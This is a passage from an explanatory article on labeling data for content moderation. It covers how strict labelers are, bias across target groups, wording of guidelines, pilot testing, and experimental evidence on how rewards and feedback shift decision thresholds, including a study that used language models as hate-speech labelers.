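Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered the same ten questions as Kennedy and colleagues' crowdworkers for the 70 reference comments and a larger set of 5,990. At least four people had labeled each comment in the larger set, and at least 75% of them had agreed on a single target group. The researchers fixed each comment's hatefulness score at the value estimated from human answers, then measured how strict each model was on that scale.

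All nine models were stricter than the median person. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more lenient (correlation 0.52).

To look for double standards, the researchers estimated how far each model's threshold shifted for each of 14 target groups. Of the 126 shifts, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at the loosest significance level the study marks. All nine models were stricter than expected about comments targeting Muslims, and most were stricter about comments targeting Jewish people. The models were generally more lenient about comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected, and the less capable ones had lower ones.

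"Expected" here means expected from the human answers, which have their own biases. If the crowdworkers were too lenient about anti-Muslim comments, an unbiased model would look too strict. The study therefore shows that the models and the crowdworkers differ in how they treat target groups, but not which is closer to a policy. As with human labelers, a single cutoff can't correct a model's thresholds if they differ by target group.

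The models' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they label as people do. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, they agreed more than people did (0.86 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect). Yet they matched the median human answer less well on this question than on any of the other nine. They seemed to apply the general label broadly and the more specific questions literally. For example, one comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only 22% of the models did.

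Changing the prompt can also move the threshold. Reversing the order of the questions made most models more lenient, and the shift was significant for the four least capable ones. A team that switches models or edits its prompt should measure the threshold again, separately for each target group.

Asking a model to imitate different kinds of people is unlikely to replace a varied pool of annotators. In their study of sexist tweets, Mohammadi and colleagues told models to answer as someone of a given age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. GPT-4o's accuracy against the human majority went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 64% to 58% in Spanish. These results give no reason to rely on the method, though the models are older and matching a majority is an odd test of whether a model can represent minorities.

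### Planning the pool

**Pool size.** A small pool can be strict or lenient by luck. If labelers' values of c have a true standard deviation of 0.28, as in the earlier example of 40 labelers, the average for a random pool of 10 will typically be about 0.09 away from the average for everyone who could have been hired. With 50 labelers, this falls to 0.04. Uneven workloads make a pool effectively smaller. If one of ten labelers does half the work and the others share the rest equally, the average is only as stable as that of 3.6 labelers with equal workloads. Capping the number of posts per person prevents this.

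**Overlap.** Some posts should go to many labelers, as Kennedy and colleagues' reference comments did, so that an auditor can compare how strict the labelers are. These shared posts should include borderline ones about each group that matters to the audit. When labelers are applying a written policy, many of the remaining posts may need only one label each, which leaves money for expert review. Measuring how opinion divides on each post takes far more labels. If 40% of the population would flag a post, an estimate from five labelers has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 takes 24 labelers.

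**Assignment.** Software should assign posts at random among the people qualified to judge them, and shuffle the order. *Hotter and Colder* found that fewer people completed later tasks, and recommends randomizing the order for each worker. Posts in a dialect should go to several people who understand it. These people should also label some of the posts given to other labelers, so that their labels can be compared. Sachdeva and colleagues warn against giving members of a minority all the comments that target their own group, and prefer to train majority labelers to notice what they miss.

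**Records.** For each label, the team should record a labeler code, the time, the item's place in the sequence and the version of the guidelines. It should keep every individual answer even after settling on a final label, and note whether that label came from a majority vote, an expert or a discussion. Sachdeva and colleagues also recommend publishing labelers' demographics, their pay, the recruitment materials, and the selection and training procedures. Demographic questions should be voluntary, and the answers are safer in a separate file. Datasets often lack demographic information. The survey of argument datasets found it for only eight of those labeled on crowdwork sites.

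If the team also keeps the test answers of applicants who failed and the past labels of people it dismissed, with the reason for each decision, an auditor can calculate d' and c for both the people it kept and the people it screened out. When the two groups have a similar d' but a different c, the screening has selected for strictness or leniency instead of skill.

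## Writing the guidelines

The same labelers can be strict or lenient depending on their instructions. Telling labelers a tweet's likely dialect, for instance, changed how many tweets they thought could offend someone. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned labelers to five versions of one task and found considerable differences between the versions in how often labelers applied the labels "hate speech" and "offensive language".

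### Asking about a feature or about a rule

A school that wants software to enforce a dress code could ask labelers whether each outfit breaks the code. It could instead ask only whether the outfit includes short shorts or a printed slogan, and let software apply the code to the answers. Logically, both methods should produce the same labels.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules about clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each rule banned three features, any one of which was a violation. The dog rule, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

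For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 crowdworkers labeled each item in each of two conditions. In one condition, workers saw no rule and said which of the three features were present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the other, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

Labels from workers who only looked for features produced more violations under all four rules than labels from workers who knew the rule. The difference was up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers who knew the rule were also less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. Answers differed most on contested items. The two groups gave significantly different answers for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals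 that workers often disagreed about.

The gap might have arisen only because workers who knew the rule also knew the setting, since a skirt can seem shorter to someone who imagines it in an office. The researchers therefore added a third condition in which workers learned the setting but not the rule, and the gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it, or whether workers judged the features before or after giving their verdict.

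Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the errors differently because wrongly deciding that a dog breaks the rule could harm its owner, while describing the dog wrongly harms nobody. If so, asking about the rule lowers labelers' cost ratio, k, and raises their threshold. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The experiment also had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it can't separate threshold from skill, though a shift in the same direction under all four rules looks more like a change in threshold.

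The team also trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against workers' judgments about the rule. Those trained on feature labels were less accurate and falsely predicted violations more often. Switching to feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise. The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models (ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text) are old and small, but a better classifier would probably reproduce the stricter labels more closely.

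This test treats people's judgments about whether a case breaks the rule as correct, which suits a team that wants to reproduce what people would decide. A landlord who wants to exclude every large dog might consider those judgments too lenient. In either case, a team that plans to turn feature labels into verdicts should first have people judge directly whether each case in a sample breaks the rule.

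### What the definition covers

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, kept the question the same and varied the definition. They asked 354 Americans to read six news articles each, from a set of 300, and rate them for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, they wrote three definitions based on different research traditions, each with a short version containing one example and a long version containing three. Each participant received one randomly chosen definition for each kind of bias.

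One definition of linguistic bias covered loaded words, such as writing that police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed the crowd". A second covered grammar that hides who is responsible, as in "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." The third covered demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". Participants saw the most bias under the first definition and the least under the third.

| Kind of bias | Largest gap between definitions (points) | Variance explained by definition | Effect of the longer version |
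|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 4.4% | 0.26 points higher |
| Gender | 0.34 | 1.1% | Not significant |
| Context (what the article omits or adds) | 0.21 | 0.4% | Not significant |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.3% | Not significant |

The shares of variance are small, but the largest gap equals 0.56 standard deviations. If a team set a cutoff that half the ratings passed under the first definition of linguistic bias, only about 29% would pass under the third. The definitions describe different things, so this isn't strictly a change in threshold, but an auditor who saw only the labels could easily mistake it for one.

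The analysis mostly treats each person's six ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The linguistic effect is large enough that it would hold even if each person counted as a single observation, but the context and political effects might not.

A definition also doesn't guarantee consistent labels. When several people rated the same article under the same definition, their agreement was only 0.39 (where 0 is chance), and for gender bias it was 0.11. The choice of definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, except for context bias.

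Making definitions longer had no clear benefit, which is a good reason not to pad them. But the long versions only elaborated on the same idea and left out edge cases and counterexamples, so this result isn't evidence against adding borderline cases.

Wessel and colleagues repeated the experiment with four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' ratings generally shifted about 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's did. A team that uses a model as a labeler therefore has even more reason to try a second definition.

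### Rules and vague standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, such as "don't drive faster than 55 miles per hour", and standards, such as "don't drive at excessive speed". A standard is quicker to write, but each person who applies it has to decide what "excessive" means.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, applied this distinction to labeling. They recruited 307 people online to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and decide whether each was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half of the entrances were. Participants received one of three sets of instructions:

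| Instructions | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | Wheelchair users can enter without another person's help | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary; ramps must be easy to use and safe | 76.8% |
| Full rules | No steps, though a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable; ramps must be easy to use and safe, and must have a handrail | 85.6% |

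Most of the improvement came from the last few details. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. Overall, accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. The difference was significant only for people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. People can't learn an unstated rule, such as that a ramp needs a handrail, through effort alone.

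Participants recognized 60% of the entrances with barriers under the vague standard and 76% under the full rules. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that they wrongly reported a barrier at about 10% of accessible entrances under the standard and 5% under the rules. If "has a barrier" is the positive label, d' rose from about 1.5 to 2.4, while c stayed at about +0.5. The rules therefore made participants better at telling the two kinds of entrance apart but left them about as lenient as before, relative to the neutral midpoint.

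However, the researchers used the full rules to decide which answers were correct. A participant with the vague standard who thought a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail would lose a point, even if that was true. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the criteria helps people apply them, as a platform needs its moderators to do, but not that rules help people judge accessibility.

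A precise rule can also be wrong, and then careful labelers will all make the same mistake. If a moderation rule lists a word as an insult and one group uses it as a greeting, labelers who follow the rule closely will mark that group's greetings as insults while accepting other groups' greetings.

### One standard or many opinions

Before writing any rules, a team needs to decide whether it wants labelers to apply its standard or give their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach "prescriptive" and the second "descriptive" in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They argue that many datasets fall between the two because their creators never chose. The labels then neither follow one standard nor clearly show what people think.

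In their experiment, three groups of 20 British crowdworkers labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

Pairs of labelers agreed on 73.9% of tweets when they gave personal opinions, 72.5% when they used the short definition, and 93.7% when they used the detailed guidelines. Asking labelers for objective judgments evidently did little to increase agreement without instructions on how to make those judgments. Röttger and colleagues had chosen tweets that earlier labelers disagreed about, so detailed guidelines would probably increase agreement less on ordinary tweets.

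These figures measure how much labelers differ, not how strict they are on average. But Röttger and colleagues also report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which makes it possible to calculate how often labelers chose the rarer answer. It made up about 20% of the labels in both the group that used personal opinions and the group given the short definition, and about 17% in the group given detailed guidelines. The calculation can't show whether the rarer answer was "hateful" or "not hateful". If it was the same in all three groups, the guidelines made labelers agree much more without greatly changing their average strictness.

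An imposed standard can change the average too. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, many of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab labelers judged each post. About 60% of the time, they said the post didn't violate Facebook's published standards, and 71% of the time, they said that in their own opinion it shouldn't be removed. They were therefore about 11 percentage points stricter when they applied Facebook's standards. A policy more permissive than its labelers should make them more lenient.

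Facebook had already judged all of these posts to be violations, so the labelers read its standards very differently from the company. Users chose which deleted posts to submit, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often Facebook makes mistakes. Published standards may not be detailed enough for labeling. Laux and colleagues note that Facebook also gave its moderators more explicit, non-public rules for graphic images.

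A classifier that enforces a policy needs labels that follow an imposed standard, so its fairness depends heavily on who wrote that standard. When labels record personal opinions instead, fairness depends more on who the labelers are.

### Telling labelers what share to expect

Guidelines sometimes mention how common positives are. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, because labelers who learn that a type of tumor makes up about 10% of cases may adjust their answers to match that ratio. Their warning is general advice from running a large labeling project, not an experimental result. It fits the evidence in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where labelers missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms as positives became more common.

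The shift could be large. Suppose labelers have a d' of 2 and consider misses and false alarms equally bad. If they believe that half of the items are positive, their best threshold is the neutral midpoint (c = 0), and they will miss 16% of positives. If they believe that only 10% are positive, their best threshold is c = +1.1, and they will miss 54%.

Telling labelers to expect violations in 10% of posts might be reasonable if that rate were correct for every batch. But if one group's posts break the rule 25% of the time, labelers who expect 10% will be too lenient with that group. Giving a separate figure for each group would be worse, because it would encourage labelers to require less evidence to flag posts from the group with the higher figure.

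### When one fault is enough

Under many rules, a single fault is enough to label the whole item as a violation. For example, a post with one threat is a threatening post, however friendly the rest is. Annotators who give one verdict on the whole item may instead judge its overall impression.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found signs of this in labels for automatic summaries. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the original document supports every sentence. The researchers had five language models check each sentence separately, then combined the answers in two ways. One method followed the rule, so a single unsupported sentence made the summary unfaithful. The other averaged the answers across sentences.

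In two of the four collections of summaries, the average matched the human labels better for all five models, and in the other two, for only three of the five. The models' mistakes could produce this pattern, since one wrongly flagged sentence changes the strict result completely but the average only a little. The researchers checked a sample of sentences by hand and concluded that the models were accurate enough to rule this out.

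In one collection, 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful drew an objection from all five models, though not always to the same sentence. In the other collections, the share was between 2% and 14%. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. This shows that the labels contain errors, but some labelers may have overlooked an unsupported sentence rather than excused it.

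If "unfaithful" or "violating" is the positive label, averaging over an item's sentences makes labelers lenient, especially toward long items. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking a rule. A ten-sentence post then has a 40% chance of containing at least one violation, but almost no chance that half its sentences are violations. If one group tends to write longer posts, labelers who average will miss more of its violations, even if they have no opinion about the group.

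Asking about each part separately prevents averaging, but it can make the labels too strict. If labelers wrongly flag 5% of harmless sentences, and the errors are independent, they will flag about 40% of harmless ten-sentence posts. The same problem may have contributed to the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found, because any one of three "yes" answers counted as a violation. A reasonable compromise is to have labelers mark the part that seems to break the rule, reread the rule, and then judge the whole post.

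### Rewriting a vague guideline

Suppose a platform's guideline reads "Flag posts that are abusive toward other people." Labelers could reasonably disagree about whether this includes teasing a friend or complaining about a stranger. A more testable version might be:

> Does this post break the following rule? A post breaks the rule if any part of it insults the looks, intelligence or character of a person readers can identify. It does not break the rule if that person is joining in the joke, or if the author is only reporting someone else's insult. If you cannot tell after reading the thread, choose "unclear".

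The borderline examples should include both answers and explain each one:

| Post | Breaks the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user calls Sam a clown, and Sam jokes back | No | Sam is joining in |
| A user calls Sam a clown, and Sam asks them to stop | Yes | Sam is not joining in |
| "Whoever designed this parking lot is a moron" | No | Readers can't identify the designer |
| A long, friendly post about a wedding that ends by mocking the bride's face | Yes | One insult is enough |
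| "My boss called me a fat pig today" | No | The author is reporting an insult |

The policy's owner has to make these decisions, and somebody may object to any of them. For instance, they may object that Sam might be joking back only to avoid looking hurt.

Ahmadzadeh and colleagues recommend a catalog of typical mistakes and an extra label such as "uncertain", so that labelers don't have to guess. Experts can then decide the uncertain cases. A team should count the "uncertain" answers separately for each group, since labelers could use them to avoid flagging one group's posts.

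### Testing the new version

Guidelines usually need several drafts. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) started with existing guidelines, but labelers agreed little and had low confidence. Their confidence rose when the researchers expanded the guidelines, and the third round added examples. But confidence alone is weak evidence of better labels. In the media-bias experiment, confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but Wessel and colleagues found no sign that they agreed more.

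A pilot should therefore compare the old and new guidelines on posts with expert answers. The team can randomly assign labelers to one version and give every labeler posts from both groups. Suppose it uses 500 posts from each group, half of them violating, and gets these results:

| | Old version, both groups | New version, group A | New version, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 90% | 80% |
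| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| d' | 1.52 | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| c | +0.08 | −0.22 | +0.28 |
| Implied threshold if 10% of posts violate the rule | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The new version raises accuracy and d' for both groups, but it also creates a double standard. Labelers now need much less evidence to flag a post from group A, and a harmless post from that group is more than twice as likely to get a violating label. The gap of 0.50 in c has a margin of error of about 0.2. With only 100 posts per group, the margin would be about 0.45, so a pilot of that size could easily miss a somewhat smaller gap.

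The pilot can also include repeated posts to check for drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, disguised 40 repeats by giving them new identifiers and mixing them in with the rest.

To find the cause of a gap between groups, the team should read the posts whose labels changed. Perhaps all the examples of friendly teasing came from group B, so labelers learned to recognize its jokes but not group A's. Adding examples from group A might fix this, but the team would need to rerun the pilot with new posts.

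## What experiments show about incentives and thresholds

Guidelines can specify a policy's threshold, but labelers may still fear one kind of error more than the policy's owner does. An employer could try to correct this by paying more for one kind of correct answer than for the other. Psychologists have tested unequal rewards for decades, mostly on students who try to remember words or compare patches of dots. On average, the rewards move people's thresholds in the right direction, but usually by much less than would maximize their earnings.

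### The threshold that earns the most

Suppose a labeler earns or loses a fixed amount for each hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain how to find the threshold that earns the most on average:

β = (1 − q)/q × (correct rejection − false alarm)/(hit − miss)

c = ln(β)/d'

Here q is the prevalence, and each outcome in the second fraction stands for the labeler's payment for it, with losses as negative numbers. The first fraction is the number of harmless posts for every violating one. The second is the difference in pay between a right and a wrong label on a harmless post, divided by the same difference on a violating post. If the payments match the policy's cost ratio, k, the second fraction equals 1/k, and the formula gives the same target for c as the one used earlier to audit a pool.

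At the best threshold, the violating curve is β times as high as the harmless one. The ratio of these heights, which also appears in the earlier formula for the implied threshold, is exp(d' × c), so the best threshold is c = ln(β)/d'.

Suppose 20% of posts violate the policy and labelers have a d' of 2. If every correct answer earns 1 cent, the optimal β is 4 and the optimal c is +0.69. Paying 2 cents for a hit halves β and lowers the optimal c to +0.35, which is still lenient because violations are rare. The optimal threshold reaches the neutral midpoint when a hit earns 4 cents.

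Penalties count too. If a correct answer earns 5 cents, a false alarm costs 10 cents and a miss costs nothing, a labeler has 15 cents at stake on each harmless post and 5 cents on each violating one, so the stakes are 3:1. (As Locke and Robinson define their symbols, their printed formula compares a correct rejection with a miss, which would give 1:3. Each error belongs with the right answer to the same item.)

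The harder it is to tell the items apart, the further the threshold should move. With a β of 5, the best c is +0.80 for someone with a d' of 2 and +1.61 for someone with a d' of 1. Someone who can't tell the items apart at all should always give the better-paid answer.

### Five points against one

Bakalar and colleagues relied on a memory experiment when they suggested that incentives could move labelers' thresholds. Curran, DeBuse and Leynes reported the experiment in *Conflict and Criterion Setting in Recognition Memory* (2007). Students counted the syllables in 40 words, then saw the same words mixed with 40 new ones and had to say which were old. In half of the tests, a correct "new" earned 5 points and a correct "old" earned 1. In the other half, the researchers swapped the rewards. Wrong answers earned nothing.

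| | "New" pays 5 points | "Old" pays 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old words called "old" | 73% | 87% |
| New words called "old" | 17% | 34% |
| d' | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Actual c | +0.17 | −0.38 |
| Ideal c | +0.95 | −0.96 |

The rewards moved c by 0.55, with a margin of error of about 0.12, and left d' almost unchanged. The ideal shift was 1.9, so the students moved 29% of that distance. Memory data usually violate the assumption of equally wide curves. Curran and colleagues also ran a version with graded confidence ratings, which avoids this problem, and again found that the rewards moved thresholds without affecting how well people told old words from new.

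The students' scores show how weakly they responded to the incentives. They averaged about 195 of 240 points when "new" was worth more and 200 when "old" was worth more. Pressing the higher-value key for every word would have earned 200, and the ideal thresholds would have earned about 211.

Even the average movement of 0.55 is slightly inflated, because the researchers excluded four students whose thresholds did not move in the intended direction. If those four students' thresholds had not moved at all, including them would lower the average to 0.50. Across the paper's three experiments, the researchers excluded eight of 109 students for this reason. The exclusions make sense for the paper's main subject, which was what happens in the brain when people shift their thresholds, but less sense for an employer who wants to know how many people will shift theirs in response to a bonus.

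The incentive was also small. Only the top scorer won money for their points, a prize of $25. Across 47 participants, that averages about 50 cents each for a session of up to two hours, on top of the payment or course credit everyone received. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unequal rewards can change thresholds separately from skill, but weak evidence of how far real pay would move them.

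In the third experiment, students had to answer within 0.7 seconds and then answered again without hurrying. The rewards shifted the hurried answers more than the unhurried ones, so labelers who rush may respond more to a bonus than those who take their time. In an opening round with equal rewards, the students had leaned toward "old" (a c of −0.30), so people don't necessarily start at the neutral midpoint.

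### Dots, faces and cash

A much larger experiment found a similar shortfall. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online, showed them two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned 3 points on one side and 1 on the other. Every participant's points counted toward a cash bonus.

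With these rewards, the median c was between 0.19 and 0.30 away from neutral, depending on the side and on whether people saw the rewards before or after the dots, compared with an ideal of about 0.7. The averages were further from neutral than the medians, so some people moved much more than others. Zheng and colleagues left out results where someone never made one kind of error, because z is then infinite. This may have removed some of the people who moved furthest, although the researchers found a similar overall pattern when they corrected those results instead.

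On other trials, participants read that one side was three times as likely to have more dots. This should move the threshold as far as a 3:1 reward does, but it moved it much further, with medians between 0.55 and 0.75 from neutral. The statement was also false, since the favored side was correct on only 66% of these trials, or about 2:1, and participants shifted their thresholds further than that ratio justified. They got no feedback, and their thresholds were the same in the second half of the experiment as in the first. The effect of a false prevalence figure in annotation guidelines could persist in the same way.

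Zheng and colleagues found that d' fell when people moved their thresholds, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 with rewards and 0.2 to 0.3 with stated probabilities. They attribute this to people being unable to hold an off-center threshold steady. If a threshold varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5, someone with a true d' of 1.6 will appear to have a d' of 1.4. The favored side changed unpredictably between trials in Zheng's experiment, while Curran and colleagues kept the rewards fixed for a whole test. A bonus that stays the same all week is more like the fixed rewards, so it may lower d' only slightly or not at all. A small fall in d' after a bonus begins doesn't necessarily mean that labelers have become careless.

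Cash doesn't guarantee a larger shift in the threshold. Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion*, paid 71 students 15 cents for one kind of correct answer in a word-memory test and 5 cents for the other, and deducted the same amounts for the matching errors. Reversing these amounts moved c by only 0.29. Telling the same students that 70% rather than 30% of the words were old moved c by 0.48, although the ideal shift was smaller than for the payments.

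The best response came from a face experiment in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020), which tested 39 people in ten sessions over six weeks. Correct answers earned 5 cents, one kind of error cost 10 cents and the other cost nothing, so the stakes were again 3:1. The test was easier in the last five sessions because participants had seen each face five times instead of once.

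| Task and rewards | Average d' | Ideal movement in c | Actual movement | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 5:1 in points | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 29% |
| Dots, 3:1 in points (medians) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Words, 3:1 in cash | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 15% |
| Faces, 3:1 in cash, sessions 1–5 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Faces, 3:1 in cash, sessions 6–10 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 78% |

The movement in each row is the distance between thresholds under two opposite reward schemes. The ideal figures are rough because most use the group's average d', and the ideal movement is larger for people with a lower d'.

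The people in the last two rows moved their thresholds about seven times as far as the students in the third row, although both groups had the same ratio of stakes and received cash. Layher and colleagues told participants that leaning toward one answer would pay, set no penalty for the less serious error, and paid people entirely by results at the end of each session. Any of these features might explain the stronger response, but nobody varied them one at a time. The average shift grew from 1.5 in the first session to 2.1 in the second. In a companion experiment, where everyone received a flat $10 a session, stated probabilities moved c by only 1.2 to 1.35, so probabilities don't always shift thresholds more than rewards do.

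### Why people stop short

Locke and Robinson collect several explanations for thresholds that move too little, including overconfidence. A higher d' calls for a smaller movement, so people who overrate their ability will stay too close to the midpoint. But overconfidence alone could explain the word experiment only if the students thought their d' was nearly 6, which would mean getting 99.8% of the words right, when they actually got 77% right. Overconfidence should also weaken the responses to rewards and to stated probabilities equally, but in the dot experiment the two were clearly not equally weakened.

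People may also misjudge probabilities, often by treating them as closer to 50% than they are. This can explain why people shift their thresholds too little when they are told the probabilities. It explains less about the experiments with unequal rewards, where half of the items were of each kind, unless people thought the better-paid kind was rarer.

A third possibility is that 5 points don't feel five times as good as 1 point. Economists often model the felt value of a reward as its amount raised to a power α, which is usually less than 1. The best c is then α times what it would otherwise be. An α of 0.29 would account for the students' behavior, and 5 points would then feel 1.6 times as good as 1 point.

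People may also want to be right. The ideal thresholds would have lowered the students' accuracy from about 77% to 71%. If people get some satisfaction from being right in addition to the points, they will compromise between accuracy and reward. That satisfaction would have to be worth nearly 6 points per word to explain the result, which seems high but isn't absurd when the points are worth so little. Zheng and colleagues favor this account because it also explains why stated probabilities often work better than rewards, since leaning toward the more likely answer makes people more accurate.

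An experiment could separate these two explanations by multiplying all the rewards by ten. If people value rewards as the power formula assumes, the ratio between the felt values won't change and neither will the threshold. If they are trading points against the satisfaction of being right, the larger rewards should count for more, and the students' thresholds would move about 79% of the ideal distance instead of 29%. None of these experiments tried this. Employers would need the result to know whether a bigger bonus would help or only a more lopsided one.

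But a wish to be accurate can't be the whole explanation. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, had students act as a security patrol. The students studied pictures of "suspicious" people and then had to pick them out from innocent ones. On one patrol, anyone they called suspicious would be questioned and searched, and they were told not to miss anyone suspicious. On the other, anyone they called suspicious would be pursued and probably injured, and they were told not to accuse the innocent.

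Students could barely tell the suspicious computer-generated figures from the innocent ones (d' was about 0.2). In one version, half of the figures were suspicious, so a student who always gave the safer answer would have avoided every serious error and lost almost no accuracy. Yet students without feedback accused between 34% and 41% of innocent people on the violent patrol and missed about 31% of suspects on the other patrol. When the researchers replaced the story with cash and charged 20 cents for each serious error, students still made about 30% of the serious errors they could have made.

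In the last version, students learned that their equipment had broken down and they had to patrol without first seeing pictures of the suspects. The instructions added that skin color, clothing, sex, posture and expression gave no clue. Always giving the safer answer would no longer have lowered their accuracy, but most students still didn't do it. Some said afterwards that they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on". Kantner and colleagues conclude that people would rather try to get each case right than lean toward the safer answer.

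If labelers behave the same way, a bonus will have less effect than it should on the posts with the weakest evidence. Labelers may look for some other basis for a decision, such as a dialect or a profile picture. The experiment didn't measure which features students used, so a new double standard is only a possibility.

### Who responds to a reward

In the face experiment, some participants moved their thresholds a long way in every session, while others barely moved them, even in the tenth session and even though this lowered their pay. The correlation between how far participants moved their thresholds in one session and in the next was typically 0.75. How far they moved was almost uncorrelated with where they put their thresholds when both errors cost the same (a typical correlation of 0.01), so an employer can't predict how a labeler will respond to a bonus from how strict the labeler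 already is.

Layher and colleagues found nothing in personality, motivation or performance on other mental tasks that explained why some people didn't shift their thresholds. They suspect these people were unwilling rather than unable, because the same people set very demanding thresholds when asked to report only answers they were highly confident about. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their participants rated their confidence as well, with "high" meaning at least a 75% chance of being right. In principle, the threshold for high confidence is the same as the best threshold under 3:1 rewards. Participants set their high-confidence threshold at a median of about 0.7 to 0.8 from neutral, around three times as far as they moved for the rewards.

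An unequal bonus can therefore make a pool less consistent. Suppose labelers' values of c have a standard deviation of 0.28, as in the earlier example of 40 labelers. If a bonus moves half of them by 0.8 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by 0.4, but the standard deviation grows to 0.49. A more extreme bonus wouldn't solve this. Stakes of 27:1 would move labelers who respond a third as much as they should by the amount that 3:1 calls for, because the logarithm of 27 is three times that of 3, but they would move labelers who respond fully three times as far as intended.

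### Feedback that moves thresholds unnoticed

The people in these experiments knew which answer paid more, but thresholds can also move without people noticing, as they did in a 2008 experiment by Han and Dobbins that Layher and colleagues describe. Han and Dobbins secretly falsified the feedback in a memory test. People gradually became readier to say "old" when false alarms were marked correct, and more reluctant when misses were.

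Feedback from gold items could have the same effect. If the answer key is too strict toward one group's posts, labelers who see their "mistakes" may learn its double standard while believing they are only becoming more accurate.

Truthful feedback can work against the policy. In the first version of the security patrol, only 30% of the figures were suspicious. On the patrol where missing a suspect was the serious error, students who received feedback had a miss rate about 10 percentage points higher than students who didn't, even though the feedback included a scolding for every miss. Kantner and colleagues think that students learned from the feedback how rare suspects were, and so became more reluctant to call anyone suspicious. When the researchers made half of the figures suspicious, feedback reduced misses. Violations are usually rare in moderation too, so feedback on a random sample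 of posts might make labelers more lenient even if the policy treats a miss as the worse error.

### Do rewards change what people see?

A labeler who flags more posts because of a bonus may be reporting the same impressions differently, or may have begun to find the posts more offensive. The difference matters if the labels will also be used as a record of how people react to the posts.

In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) showed people a line on a screen for half a second. People then either said whether it was longer or shorter than a 400-pixel reference line, or used a mouse to draw a line as long as the one they had seen. They didn't know which task was coming until the line had disappeared. For part of the session, they lost 5 points for wrongly answering "long"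 and 1 point for wrongly answering "short", and for the rest the penalties were reversed.

The penalties had a large effect on people's answers, shifting the length at which they were equally likely to say "long" or "short" by about 21 pixels between the two schemes. But the lines they drew were practically the same, with an average difference of about 1 pixel in the wrong direction. Other participants saw lines with arrowheads that create a well-known optical illusion, which changed both their answers and their drawings. The drawing task could therefore detect a change in what people saw, so in this experiment, at least, the payoffs changed only what people reported.

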